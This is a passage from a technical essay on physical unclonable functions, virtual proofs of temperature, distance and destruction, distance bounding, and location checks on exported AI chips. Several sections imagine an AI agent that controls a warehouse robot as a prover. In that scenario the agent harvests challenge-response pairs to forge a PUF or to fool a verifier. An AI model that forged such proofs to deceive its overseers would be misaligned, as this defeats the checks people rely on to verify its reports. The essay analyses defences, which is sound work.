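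A PUF that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another, so a designer who tests only one method could wrongly declare it secure. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the XOR arbiter PUF that gives each circuit a different challenge. With five circuits, the neural network failed even with 100 million pairs, while logistic regression reached 96% accuracy with 4.5 million. The neural network had been the stronger method against ordinary XOR arbiter PUFs.

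The number of challenge-response pairs an attacker has matters just as much. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* reports attacks that needed about a tenth as many pairs as earlier ones. A design that was safe against an attacker with a million pairs may therefore become vulnerable without any change to the hardware.

A recent claim shows how little such a test can prove. In *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*, Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a PUF they built from resistors and capacitors. They collected 80,000 pairs in each of its configurations and trained five standard types of model, which correctly predicted between 50% and 53% of the bits in new responses. The researchers conclude that the responses are "unlearnable".

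That conclusion is much too strong. Of the true responses, 55% were ones, so a forger who always answered 1 would have beaten all five models. If the models missed this simple pattern, they may well have missed more complicated ones. The number of pairs was also small. Li and colleagues needed 80,000 pairs to model a PUF that gave different challenges to four circuits, and 56 times as many when they added a fifth circuit.

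Fei and colleagues want to replace such tests with a calculation of how well any forger could do. Their software simulates over a million PUFs, selects those that agree on the known responses, and checks how often they agree on new ones. This is an improvement because the result doesn't depend on a particular learning method, but the calculation requires an accurate mathematical model of the PUF, which may not exist for a new material.

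### Limiting access

If a forger needs millions of pairs, one defence is to give out fewer. Li and colleagues assume that a "lockdown" protocol prevents outsiders from freely sending the PUF challenges, so they get only the pairs they intercept. An arbiter-based PUF produces one bit per challenge, so each 128-bit test uses 128 pairs. If the operator checked the warehouse robot every five minutes, an eavesdropper would collect 2 million pairs in about eight weeks, which was enough to model eight combined circuits on a real chip. With one check a day, collecting that many would take more than 40 years.

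If the prover is the AI agent that runs the robot, the agent is a bigger worry than an eavesdropper. It could send the PUF challenges all day unless the chip blocked them. Blocking only repeated challenges would not be enough, because the attack by Sayadi and colleagues doesn't need repeats. They describe a countermeasure that works, but it takes up a lot of space on the chip compared with the PUF.

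Another approach is to make reading slow. *Strong PUFs* describes a grid of random electronic components that can store up to 10 billion bits per square centimetre. The bits are independent, so knowing some of them provably doesn't help to predict the rest, even with machine learning. The wiring works only at low speed, and trying to read the bits faster destroys it.

At a hypothetical 100 bits per second, reading 10 billion bits would take about three years. A forger who had the object for a month would know less than 3% of the bits and would have to guess the rest. The protection therefore depends on how long the forger has had the object. An agent that controlled a robot for several years could read every bit.

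### New circuits and optical systems

Designers can also add more circuits. Li and colleagues could not model the version with different challenges once it combined seven circuits, even with 100 million pairs. But each additional circuit makes the PUF's responses less reliable, since noise in any one circuit can flip the final bit. In Sayadi and colleagues' noisiest simulation, 97% of a single circuit's responses stayed the same over ten measurements, compared with 66% for 15 combined circuits. The verifier then has to accept more errors, which also helps the forger.

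Others have turned to optical systems and new materials, where the physics is more complicated. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi's survey includes a 2026 lithium niobate chip that scatters light nonlinearly, so the simple sum of T's no longer describes it. Its designers report strong resistance to modelling. The survey also lists a 2025 PUF made from tiny wires, on which the tested AI models stayed below 62% accuracy. Even 62% accuracy would let a forger pass the 128-bit test about 200,000 times as often as guessing would.

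Some of the most impressive numbers come from simulations. *Reconfigurable Silicon Photonics Extreme Learning Machine with Random Non-linearities* (Sarantoglou, Karydis and colleagues, 2025) reports a probability of cloning as low as 10⁻¹⁵ for an optical chip that also works as a neural network. The simulation was based on measurements of a real optical filter, but such a small number depends entirely on the simulation being right about extremely rare events.

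Arnal Martínez and colleagues ran a more direct test on their two optical chips. They measured the phase shifts that manufacturing had left in all 72 units of both chips, then adjusted one chip to match the other's phases. With a simpler readout of 26 bits per challenge, the two chips' responses differed in 44.5% of the bits before the adjustment and 29.1% after it. The remaining difference is still about ten times the difference between repeated measurements of one chip, so other flaws, such as uneven splitting of the light, evidently matter too.

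The adjusted chip was nevertheless much closer to the original. If the differences between responses followed a bell curve, about a third of its 26-bit responses would pass a test that allowed 25% errors, so the verifier would need a stricter threshold or more challenges. The experiment tested only an imitation in hardware, so it doesn't show how well a program could learn the chip's responses.

The manufacturing barrier isn't absolute either. Nikolopoulos studies "twin" PUFs, which a manufacturer makes as similar as possible so that two people can derive the same secret key from them. Other researchers have made such twins with very fine 3D printing and with carbon nanotubes. Nikolopoulos argues that this doesn't contradict unclonability, because the twins are not exact copies and a trusted manufacturer makes them together, whereas a cloner has to imitate an existing object without permission.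 That argument is reasonable for forgers who get hold of a finished PUF, but a dishonest manufacturer could keep a twin, so a verifier who buys a PUF of this kind has to trust that nobody did.

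## Proving temperature, distance and destruction from afar

A correct answer from a PUF shows that somebody has access to a particular object. The verifier often wants to know something else, such as whether a cold store is really cold or whether a customer has scrapped an old part. The responses of many PUFs change with temperature, position or damage. Rührmair uses these changes, which engineers normally treat as a defect, as evidence. If an object gives a certain answer only at 5 °C, that answer is evidence that the object is at 5 °C.

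Verifiers usually get readings from a place they can't visit by installing a sealed sensor that signs its measurements with a secret key. This fails if someone breaks the seal or extracts the key. In a virtual proof, the verifier uses no such sensor and instead prepares one or more witness objects and gives them to the prover. The prover may open, inspect and alter these objects with any technology available at the time, but must still be unable to prove a false claim.

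Rührmair published the idea in 2014, after describing it in patent documents from 2009 and 2010. The protocols below all need a private set-up, in which the verifier makes the objects and secretly records something about them. (Versions without this step rely on response times.)

### Proving a temperature

The witness object is an electronic strong PUF whose responses depend on its temperature. The proof works as follows:

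1. The verifier divides the temperature range into levels, for example 20 levels that are 5 °C apart.
2. The verifier holds the chip at each level in turn, sends it random challenges, and privately stores each challenge with its response and the temperature.
3. The verifier gives the chip to the prover.
4. Later, the prover claims that the chip is at temperature T. The verifier picks some of the challenges stored for T and sends them.
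5. The prover applies them to the chip and sends back the responses.
6. The verifier accepts the claim if the responses match the stored ones, perhaps allowing a few errors, and deletes the entries used.

The verifier can't know in advance which temperatures the prover will claim, so each level needs enough entries for all the proofs. With 100 challenges per proof, 1,000 proofs and 20 levels, the list has 2 million entries. A chip that answers 1,000 challenges per second would fill it in about half an hour, not counting the time to heat and cool the chip. Halving the steps between levels from 5 °C to 2.5 °C would double the list.

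However, most challenges are useless for checking temperature. One of the chips Rührmair suggests is the bistable ring PUF, a loop of logic gates that settles into one of two states. In published measurements, between 5.8% and 9.9% of its responses depended on temperature and were fairly stable at any one temperature. If the verifier picked challenges at random and most of the others gave the same answer hot or cold, a chip at the wrong temperature would still answer at least about 90% correctly. The verifier therefore has to find the sensitive challenges first. To end up with 100,000 of them, it must test 1 to 1.7 million challenges at every temperature level.

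The proof also assumes that nobody can predict new responses from known ones, at any temperature. This is a strong assumption, because the prover has the chip and can measure it in an oven or a freezer for months. Both of Rührmair's candidate chips look weaker now than in 2014. For the bistable ring, outside testers found that changing one bit of a challenge left the response unchanged 88% of the time, and Xu (2016), in *Intrinsic Functions for Securing CMOS Computation*, devotes a chapter to machine-learning attacks on the design and to combining several rings as a defence. The other candidate was an XOR arbiter PUF with 8, 12 or 16 circuits, and Li and colleagues have since modelled the 8-circuit version. A prover would need more data than they did to forge responses at every temperature, but would have plenty of time to collect it.

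If these assumptions hold, an accepted proof shows that this chip was at temperature T when it produced the answers, at some time between the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. It doesn't show the temperature of anything else, so a chip in a small refrigerator would pass even if the warehouse around it were hot.

### Possession and access

The proof also does not necessarily show where the chip is. Rührmair distinguishes proof of possession from proof of access. Correct answers prove possession if the prover's system is closed, meaning that only messages to and from the verifier go in or out, because the object must then be inside. A bank card inside a cash machine is close to this case. If the system is open, correct answers prove only access, since someone elsewhere could be holding the object and passing on its answers.

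The AI agent in the warehouse has a network connection, so its system is open. Correct answers from a witness chip would show that a chip somewhere was at 5 °C, and that the agent could communicate with whoever had it. A short deadline for the answers can limit how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light.

### Tests of temperature proofs

The 2014 paper contained no experiments. *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Ruhrmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reports proof-of-concept experiments confirming that the temperature proof and the optical proofs of distance and destruction work in practice. Such experiments can show that the objects behave as the protocols require, but it remains a matter of conjecture whether a better-equipped prover could predict the responses.

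Chatterjee, Sahoo and colleagues tested a different temperature protocol on eight programmable chips between −20 and 80 °C in *Trustworthy Proofs for Sensor Data using FPGA based Physically Unclonable Functions* (2018). Because they worried that a PUF might behave the same way at two neighbouring temperature levels, they had the device read an ordinary thermometer and add a code for that temperature range to the verifier's challenge. Each range therefore has its own set of challenges. The PUF returns four bits.

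The chips' reliability over the whole range was between 79% and 88%, so roughly 12% to 21% of the bits changed. These figures matter most if the thermometer is wrong. The device then adds the code for the wrong range, but the verifier expects that same code, because it comes from the reading the device reported. Only the effect of temperature on the circuit can expose the error. If each bit changes independently with a probability of 12% to 21%, all four bits will still match 39% to 60% of the time. One question per reading, as in this protocol, is therefore far too few. Over 100 questions, 48 to 84 of the 400 bits would be wrong, which the verifier could notice if a chip at the right temperature made clearly fewer errors. (Some of the measured changes are probably ordinary noise, so the effect of temperature alone may be smaller.)

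Chatterjee and colleagues also set themselves an easier task than Rührmair did. Their forger can interfere with messages but doesn't have the PUF and can't control the temperature. The device encrypts its messages, which requires a secret key, something virtual proofs were supposed to avoid.

The security claims are overstated even against this weaker forger. A program trained on 200,000 pairs predicted each bit with 76% to 79% accuracy, and about 39% of complete four-bit responses. At that rate a forger would need only two or three tries on average to pass, yet the researchers treat the program as having failed and call the proof "computationally unforgeable". Bias in the bits also makes guessing easier. Someone who always picked the more common value of each bit would be right about 10% of the time, compared with 6.25% if the bits were unbiased, but the researchers calculate that bias lowers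 the chance to about 4.4%.

More recent work has mostly pursued other goals. *An Evaluation of LM35 Temperature Sensors as Physical Unclonable Functions* (Brimah, Neisarian and colleagues, 2025) studies whether small differences between mass-produced thermometers can identify each one. A verifier could then identify which thermometer replied, but not whether its reading was true. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes how memory cells that are stable at room temperature can become unreliable in heat or cold, depending on how far the temperature is from that at enrolment. Ordinary memory chips therefore show the physical effect that a temperature proof needs, but they are weak PUFs, so a prover could record every response at every temperature.

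Oun, Das and colleagues come closer to a proof of sensor data in *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026). They simulated a water tank with a level sensor and a PUF that checks the sensor's readings. During five hours of normal operation, 72 of 286,281 samples caused false alarms, and the system detected every fault they introduced, including a sabotaged sensor that reported false levels. But the system also includes a simple check for unusually large changes in the readings, and that check caught the faults. Judging by the output codes, the PUF's only alarms were the 72 false ones, so the experiment provides hardly any evidence for the PUF, though it is decent evidence for checking for sudden jumps.

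### Proving a distance

To prove a distance, Rührmair uses two scattering blocks like the one in Pappu's optical PUF. A laser enters the front block at a point and angle that the verifier chooses. The light scatters, crosses the gap, scatters again in the rear block and forms a speckle pattern on a camera. During set-up, the verifier places the blocks at each distance in the range and records the patterns for random points and angles. The rest of the proof works like the one for temperature.

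The pattern depends on the gap because light crosses it at many angles. A wave that crosses a gap of width d at an angle θ from the straight path advances in phase by

2π · d · cos θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength. Suppose the gap widens by one wavelength. A wave going straight across (cos θ = 1) advances by one more full cycle, while a wave at 60 degrees (cos θ = 0.5) advances by only half a cycle. If the two used to arrive in step, they now cancel. For a red laser, one wavelength is about 0.0006 millimetres, and Rührmair expects the method to resolve distances down to about that size. It doesn't work for blocks that are metres apart.

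Finer steps make the list much longer. Covering one millimetre in steps of 0.001 millimetres takes 1,000 levels, so 1,000 proofs with 100 questions each would need 100 million stored patterns.

The verifier has to assume that nobody can copy the blocks or calculate their joint pattern at a given distance without placing them that far apart. An accepted proof then shows that these two blocks were the claimed distance apart, in the prescribed alignment, when the prover measured the answers. In the simplest case, it shows that they were side by side. Rührmair mentions bank cards in cash machines and weapons inspections as possible uses, but a block attached to a missile proves the missile's position only if nobody can detach it.

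Because these objects are so sensitive, an honest prover can also fail. Rührmair expects standard precision mounts to hold the blocks accurately enough, because Pappu had used them to put a block back and get nearly the same pattern. Temperature may be harder to control, and a change in it could make a prover fail even with the blocks at the right distance. In a test of a single optical PUF, *Photonic Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020) found that the speckle pattern matched its reference much less well when the room temperature varied over a 5 °C range, unless the device kept its own temperature steady.

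### Proving destruction

There is no obvious way to prove what a pile of ashes used to be. Rührmair's method of proving destruction works only for specially made objects that leave recognisable remains, so he says "irreversible modification" might be a better name.

The verifier makes a small scattering block and records some of its responses, then encases it completely in a second scattering material, for example one with a lower melting point, and records responses from the combined block. To prove destruction, the prover first answers questions about the combined block, then melts or dissolves the outer layer and answers questions about the inner block. Several layers would allow several proofs in a row.

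This requires four assumptions. The combined block has too many challenges for the prover to record all the responses before removing the layer. Nobody can copy the block, since the prover could otherwise destroy a copy instead. Nobody can put the outer layer back. Nobody can learn the inner block's responses, by measurement or simulation, while the layer is still there.

An accepted proof shows that the outer layer came off between the verifier's first question about the combined block and the prover's last answer about the inner one. The inner block survives. Rührmair suggests using such an object as a licence for films or music. A customer could destroy it to show that they had given up the right to play them.

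Another version uses photons and relies on quantum mechanics instead of a block that nobody can copy. The verifier randomly gives each photon a polarisation from one of two pairs, either 0 and 90 degrees or 45 and 135 degrees. The verifier keeps these choices secret and sends the photons to the prover, who stores them. Later, the verifier names one of the two pairs at random for each photon, and the prover uses that pair to measure the photon and reports the result. About half the time, this is the pair the verifier used to prepare the photon, and the result must match the original polarisation. The verifier ignores the other results, which are random.

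A prover who measured a photon early would not have known which pair to use. If the prover picked one at random, the answer would be right for 75% of the photons that the verifier checks. Quantum mechanics allows a cleverer measurement, but even the best one is right only about 85% of the time. The verifier checks each photon with a probability of one half, so the chance of getting through with k photons measured early is at most

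(½ + ½ × 0.854)ᵏ ≈ 0.927ᵏ

For 100 photons this is about 1 in 2,000, and for 200 photons about 1 in 4 million. A successful proof therefore shows that the prover measured nearly all the photons, and so irreversibly changed them, after the verifier named the pairs and before the answers arrived. If the prover could choose the pairs, the proof would show only that the measurements happened before the answers arrived, possibly years earlier.

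The prover needs ideal equipment and a way to store photons without disturbing them. Such storage was still a research problem when Rührmair wrote. Real storage loses or alters some photons, so the verifier has to tolerate these errors without accepting a cheating prover.

### Monitoring a sealed room

The largest demonstration of these ideas so far used a whole room as the witness object. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to check, without frequent visits or cameras in a secret bunker, that nuclear warheads stay in storage. They filled a six-metre steel container with empty drums and installed two radio antennas and 20 small motorised mirrors. Radio waves bounce around the container, so the received signal depends on the position of everything inside. A challenge sets the angles of the mirrors, and the response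 is the strength of the signal at 100 frequencies.

The verifier visits once to install the equipment, record a secret list of challenges and their responses, and seal the room. After that, the verifier regularly sends challenges, which the prover must answer quickly. Some are random challenges that aren't on the list, so the prover can't tell which answers the verifier can check.

Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same challenge varied little compared with the differences between challenges. Moving one drum by about 1 millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation. Moving it by 7.5 millimetres had as large an effect as removing it.

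The prover can't record every response. Counting only mirror positions that make a detectable difference, there are about 8²⁰, or 10¹⁸, challenges, and measuring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take more than 10 billion years. A full simulation of the radio waves would have to finish within seconds and involve about a trillion unknowns. According to Tobisch and colleagues, a simulation of that size was about 1,000 times larger than the biggest ones run on supercomputers at the time.

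Machine learning is a more serious threat. With 16 to 20 mirrors, the researchers' best neural network could not fool the verifier after training on a million pairs. But its errors fell steadily as they added data, and they estimate that about 3 million pairs would be enough to fool the verifier with 16 mirrors and 11 million with 20. Collecting these would take two and eight weeks of continuous measurement, respectively. A prover who owns the bunker and stores warheads there for years would have enough time to do this.

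The researchers found that adding mirrors helps, because the data needed grows as a power of the number of mirrors. Going by their two estimates, doubling the number to 40 would multiply the data needed by nearly 60. That would extend eight weeks to about nine years, if the trend continues that far and nobody finds a much better learning method. Tobisch and colleagues expect better neural networks to reduce the data needed only by a constant factor. This seems optimistic for a system that has to work for decades, since even a tenfold reduction would turn nine years into less than one.

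An accepted proof shows that the room hasn't changed since the visit, but not that the objects in it were ever real warheads. The method also works better for things that stay still than for things that move. To confirm that the robot had put the crate in a new bay, the warehouse operator would need responses recorded with the crate already there and everything else in its place.

### Why a camera is much harder than a thermometer

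A thermometer with 20 levels has 20 possible readings, so the verifier can record a PUF's responses to all of them in advance. A camera with p pixels, each with s levels of brightness, can record sᵖ different images. For one million pixels and 256 levels, sᵖ has more than 2.4 million digits, so no verifier could record a PUF's responses to every possible image.

Rührmair suggests treating each pixel as a separate light sensor with its own proof. The list then grows with p × s instead of sᵖ. With 100 questions per proof and 1,000 proofs, the camera in the example would need

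100 × 1,000 × 1,000,000 × 256 ≈ 26 trillion entries

At one bit per response, the responses alone would take up about 3.2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. If all the pixels could respond at once, 30 times per second, recording all the responses would take about ten days.

The list may therefore be manageable, but the camera would be difficult to build. Every pixel would need its own unpredictable behaviour that changes only with the light. The scene would also have to stay still for more than three seconds, the time the pixels would need at that speed to respond to 100 challenges. Rührmair proposed a similar approach for microphones, with a separate proof for each frequency, and left the details of both devices to future research.

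Even a perfect camera of this kind would prove only how much light reached each pixel, so staged scenes would still pass.

### When the forger knows everything about the object

All the proofs with PUFs assume that the prover can't calculate the responses, even after examining the object. Rührmair argues that optical objects meet this assumption because the calculation would be too large even if the prover knew the position of every particle. The physical keys proposed in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) don't meet it, because their responses can be computed from a scan, which the paper lists as a remaining gap. The scan takes hours and leaves traces, which would deter a thief but not a prover who is allowed to keep the object.

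Boris Škorić proposed quantum readout to authenticate an optical PUF even when a forger knows all its responses. If the verifier sent the challenge as ordinary bright light, a forger without the object could measure the light, look up the right response and send back matching light. The verifier instead sends one or a few photons in a randomly chosen state. Measuring them destroys most of the information they carry, so the forger can't find out exactly what the challenge was. The real object changes the light without measuring it, and the verifier, who knows the challenge, checks whether the returning light is in the right state.

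For a forger who tries to measure the challenge, the chance of passing one round is at most

(n + 1) / (n + K)

where n is the number of photons and K is the number of independent patterns from which the verifier can build a challenge. With K = 1,000, a single photon gives the forger a chance of about 0.2%. With 200 photons, which are easier to work with because some always get lost, the chance is about 17% per round, or about 2 in 100 million over ten rounds.

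The verifier can therefore publish everything recorded about the object. But the method is secure only if nobody can copy the object or build an optical device that transforms light in the same way without measuring the light. The proofs also assume that the authentication equipment is tamper-resistant, which is hard to guarantee at the prover's end. Physicists have demonstrated quantum readout in the laboratory, but the photons have to travel to the object and back, which limits the method to less than about 10 kilometres. Rührmair's proofs with PUFs need only an ordinary digital connection.

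## Response time and the speed of light

A deadline for the answers in a temperature proof can limit how far away the witness chip is, which the answers alone don't show. If they must arrive within a millisecond, the chip can't be on another continent. A deadline can also show that the prover has a real object rather than a simulation, as long as simulating the object takes longer than the deadline allows. The distance limit follows from the speed of light, which no AI system can exceed, but ruling out a simulation depends on an estimate of how fast a forger could calculate the answers.

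### How a deadline limits distance

In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum showed how to turn a response time into a maximum distance. They wanted to stop criminals from secretly relaying messages between a victim's device and a distant terminal. In outline, their protocol works as follows:

1. The prover picks a list of random bits and sends the verifier a commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
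2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts a clock.
3. The prover compares it with the next bit on the list and immediately returns 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.
4. They repeat this many times.
5. The prover reveals the list and signs a record of the whole exchange, which the verifier checks.

Each correct reply depends on a bit that the verifier has just chosen. To answer in time, a prover who is too far away would have to reply before that bit arrived. Such a reply would be a guess, with a half chance of being right. The chance of guessing 20 replies in a row correctly is about 1 in a million. The signature stops a stranger nearby from answering in the prover's place.

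If a reply takes time t, the prover's distance d is at most

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a reply after 1 millisecond puts the prover within 150 km. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce this to 100 km. But a dishonest prover might use a radio link, so only the 150 km is certain.

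Real replies also spend time in routers and processors. A chip 10 km away might need 0.07 milliseconds for the signal's round trip and 0.93 milliseconds for everything else. The verifier measures only the total of 1 millisecond, so it can safely conclude only that the chip is within 150 km.

Subtracting the usual processing time from the response time can make a forger with faster equipment seem closer than they are. If a reply takes 1 millisecond and honest provers spend 0.9 milliseconds processing the question, the remaining 0.1 milliseconds would put the prover within 15 km. But a forger who needs only 0.1 milliseconds for processing could reply just as quickly from 135 km away. Every microsecond that the verifier allows for processing lets such a forger be another 150 metres away, which is why Brands and Chaum made the timed step so simple.

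The reply would have to come back within 0.2 microseconds to show that the witness chip is within 30 metres of a trusted timer at the warehouse door. The chip in the temperature example answered 1,000 challenges per second, or one per millisecond, which is far too slow unless the verifier could be sure that nobody can read the chip faster.

Response times can show that a prover is near but not that it is far away, because a nearby prover can delay its reply. A chip in the next room that waits 100 milliseconds before answering will look as if it could be 15,000 km away. To show that a chip is outside a country, the verifier therefore has to show that it is close to somewhere else. For example, the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a verifier timing replies from the Taiwanese coast there would need one within 0.87 milliseconds to rule out the Chinese mainland.

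### Proposals for locating AI chips

Practical interest in distance bounding now comes mainly from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, proposes using response times to locate AI chips. Many advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key that they can use to sign messages. Trusted servers in known places, called landmarks, would send a chip a request, time its signed reply and calculate how far away it could be. IAPS expects this to be accurate to within about 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and anyone can fake them with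 about $200 of equipment.

In an unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, each landmark sends the chip about 20 requests and uses only the fastest reply, because congestion can only delay a reply. The landmarks also regularly send requests to each other to measure how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The note cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

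This calibration improves accuracy for honest users but weakens the guarantee. Suppose a reply takes 4 milliseconds. In that time, light could travel 600 km and back, and a signal in a perfectly straight fibre could travel 400 km and back. If ordinary internet traffic usually covers only 200 km and back, the calibrated system will put the chip within 200 km. Someone with a private, direct cable could then pass the check from 400 km away. IAPS warns about this use of "dark fibre", meaning unused cables already in the ground.

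According to the design note, such attacks take a lot of money and expertise. That is probably true for a smuggler with a dozen chips, but Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments can contain 10,000 chips, which would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of a private cable would not deter a smuggler on that scale.

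A valid reply shows only that the chip's key is near the landmark. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer near the landmark and use the chip in another country. Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a key in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

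### Trials so far

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, with ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia has also developed its own location software, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarizes a Reuters report. The software measures the delay to Nvidia's servers and is optional for customers.

The most detailed published figures come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented AI chips from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers said. For two of the machines, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices whose positions are public. They assumed signals travel at the speed of light in fibre.

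| Machine | Devices or servers that gave usable times | Radius around the closest one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik |

The accuracy depended mainly on how close the nearest measuring device was. For the B200, the fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds. In the Sofia test, the machine itself contacted a sparser set of servers, and the fastest reply took about 32 milliseconds. The researchers had to discard one device in the B200 test because its time was physically impossible for its registered position. A public network of volunteers' devices is convenient, but the verifier has to trust the devices' registered positions.

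These results show what delay measurements can achieve when the host cooperates. The measurements gave no evidence that any provider was cheating, so they don't show how often the method would catch a provider that cheats.

Alpay and Alpay argue unconvincingly that their method also stops relays by combining the location with a fingerprint of the chip's memory timings. In the B200 test, the quick reply came from an open network port and didn't involve the AI chip. Measuring the chip's memory took much longer, about 2.5 seconds for one full sweep, which is enough time for a signal to go round the world many times. A computer near the measuring devices could therefore answer the timed questions while a chip on another continent supplied the fingerprint. To prevent this, the fingerprint would have to be part of the timed reply.

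### Cost, silence and couriers

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also point out that a chip can't reply until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so it can disappear unnoticed during shipping. Even after installation, a smuggler can keep the chip offline. The only warning is then the missing reply, which is useful only if the authorities have a register of which chips should be answering.

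Inspectors can physically check chips that don't respond, but these inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China.

They also suggest a kind of distance bounding by courier. The authorities would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip still in the country could easily get there in time. The limit on distance is weak, since a plane can cross the world in a day, but a smuggler would have to get the chip out of the data centre and through customs at short notice.

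Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared the main options. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and response times were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough, though he said timing still has serious limitations. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than response times did. A method can be worth a few million dollars a year even if it doesn't catch everyone.

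### The legal position in 2026

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that they haven't gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In mid-November it was still not law, and negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill.

The bill would accept periodic inspections instead of response-time checks, according to the committee's text as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, while an earlier version allowed 180 days. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give owners time to move things around.

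The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Its own software makes Foster's account plausible, though software that works for willing customers may not work against smugglers.

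### Objects that anyone can simulate, but only slowly

With an ordinary PUF, the verifier has to keep a secret list of answers. Rührmair (2009), in *SIMPL Systems*, proposed a system that needs no secret list. A SIMPL system ("simulation possible, but laborious") is an object with a public description from which anyone can calculate its response to any challenge, but the real object responds faster than the calculation. Beckmann and Potkonjak independently proposed much the same thing under the name "public PUF".

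The verifier identifies the holder of such an object by sending random challenges and timing the replies. Late replies count as wrong. The verifier then checks the on-time replies by simulating the object, with no deadline. The method uses no key or list of answers that someone could steal.

The times have to be in the right order:

T(honest simulation) > T(fastest forger) > T(measurement)

Measuring the real object is the fastest way to get an answer. The fastest forger, who may have special hardware and better software, takes longer, and an honest user with an ordinary computer takes longest. The verifier sets a deadline no longer than the fastest forger needs, but it must still give the holder of the real object enough time to reply.

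The object must stay faster than the forger even under a determined attack. In Rührmair's definition, the forger gets the public description and a long time to study it, can collect many of the object's responses, and can even borrow the object for a while. The forger must then answer a new random challenge without the object. In the 2009 paper, the system is secure if the forger almost never finds the right response within twice the time the object needs.

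A factor of two is small for cryptography, where breaking a code usually takes vastly longer than using it. But a very large gap would also cause a problem, because the verifier has to run the slow simulation too.

### How network delays hide the gap

The real object might respond in 10 nanoseconds and the fastest simulation in 20, a difference no verifier could notice over the internet. Rührmair's later *SIMPL Systems* paper therefore suggests long chains, in which each response determines the next challenge. A forger can't split the work among many computers, because nobody knows the next challenge until the previous response is ready.

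Variation in network delay can hide the difference in speed between the object and a forger. Suppose a chain of 100,000 steps takes the object 1 millisecond and the forger 2, and the network adds between 20 and 30 milliseconds, with every value in that range equally likely. Honest replies then arrive after 21 to 31 milliseconds and forged ones after 22 to 32. To accept every honest reply, the verifier has to set the deadline at 31 milliseconds, which also lets through 90% of the forged ones. Lowering the deadline to 22 milliseconds would keep out the forger but reject 90% of the honest replies.

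Averaging many replies would reveal the difference in response time between a forger and an honest prover if both had the same connection. But the forger can cut far more than a millisecond of travel time by moving closer to the verifier, while an honest prover may be on the other side of the world.

A longer chain solves this problem. With 100 million steps, the object takes 1 second and the forger takes 2, so genuine replies arrive after at most 1.03 seconds and forged ones after at least 2.02. A deadline of 1.5 seconds separates them. However, the longer chain also takes the verifier longer to simulate. If an ordinary computer is 1,000 times slower than the object, checking one reply takes about 17 minutes, though the verifier can check just a random sample of replies.

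The chain multiplies the object's and the forger's times by the same number, so it can't help once the object is no longer faster. If the object was twice as fast as the forger and a new chip doubles the forger's speed, the two will finish together however long the chain is.

### Public virtual proofs

Such objects could in principle also prove physical facts. A public virtual proof needs no private set-up, unlike the temperature proofs with PUFs, and the prover could even build the object. Rührmair imagines a SIMPL system whose responses depend on its temperature. The prover claims a temperature, and the verifier sends random challenges and checks that the replies arrive in time. The verifier then simulates the object at the claimed temperature to check whether the replies are correct.

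This would be remarkable, since people would not normally trust a thermometer built by the party being checked. But Rührmair presents the protocol as hypothetical, because no one had yet found a SIMPL system with the necessary sensitivity to temperature. The simulation would also have to be accurate at every temperature, and the real object would have to respond faster than any forger at each one. Network delays must again be small compared with the difference in response time between the forger and the object.

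### How far the hardware has got

The object in a SIMPL system must be complicated enough to be slow to simulate but simple enough that an ordinary user can still simulate it, and it must give the same response every time. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen designs.

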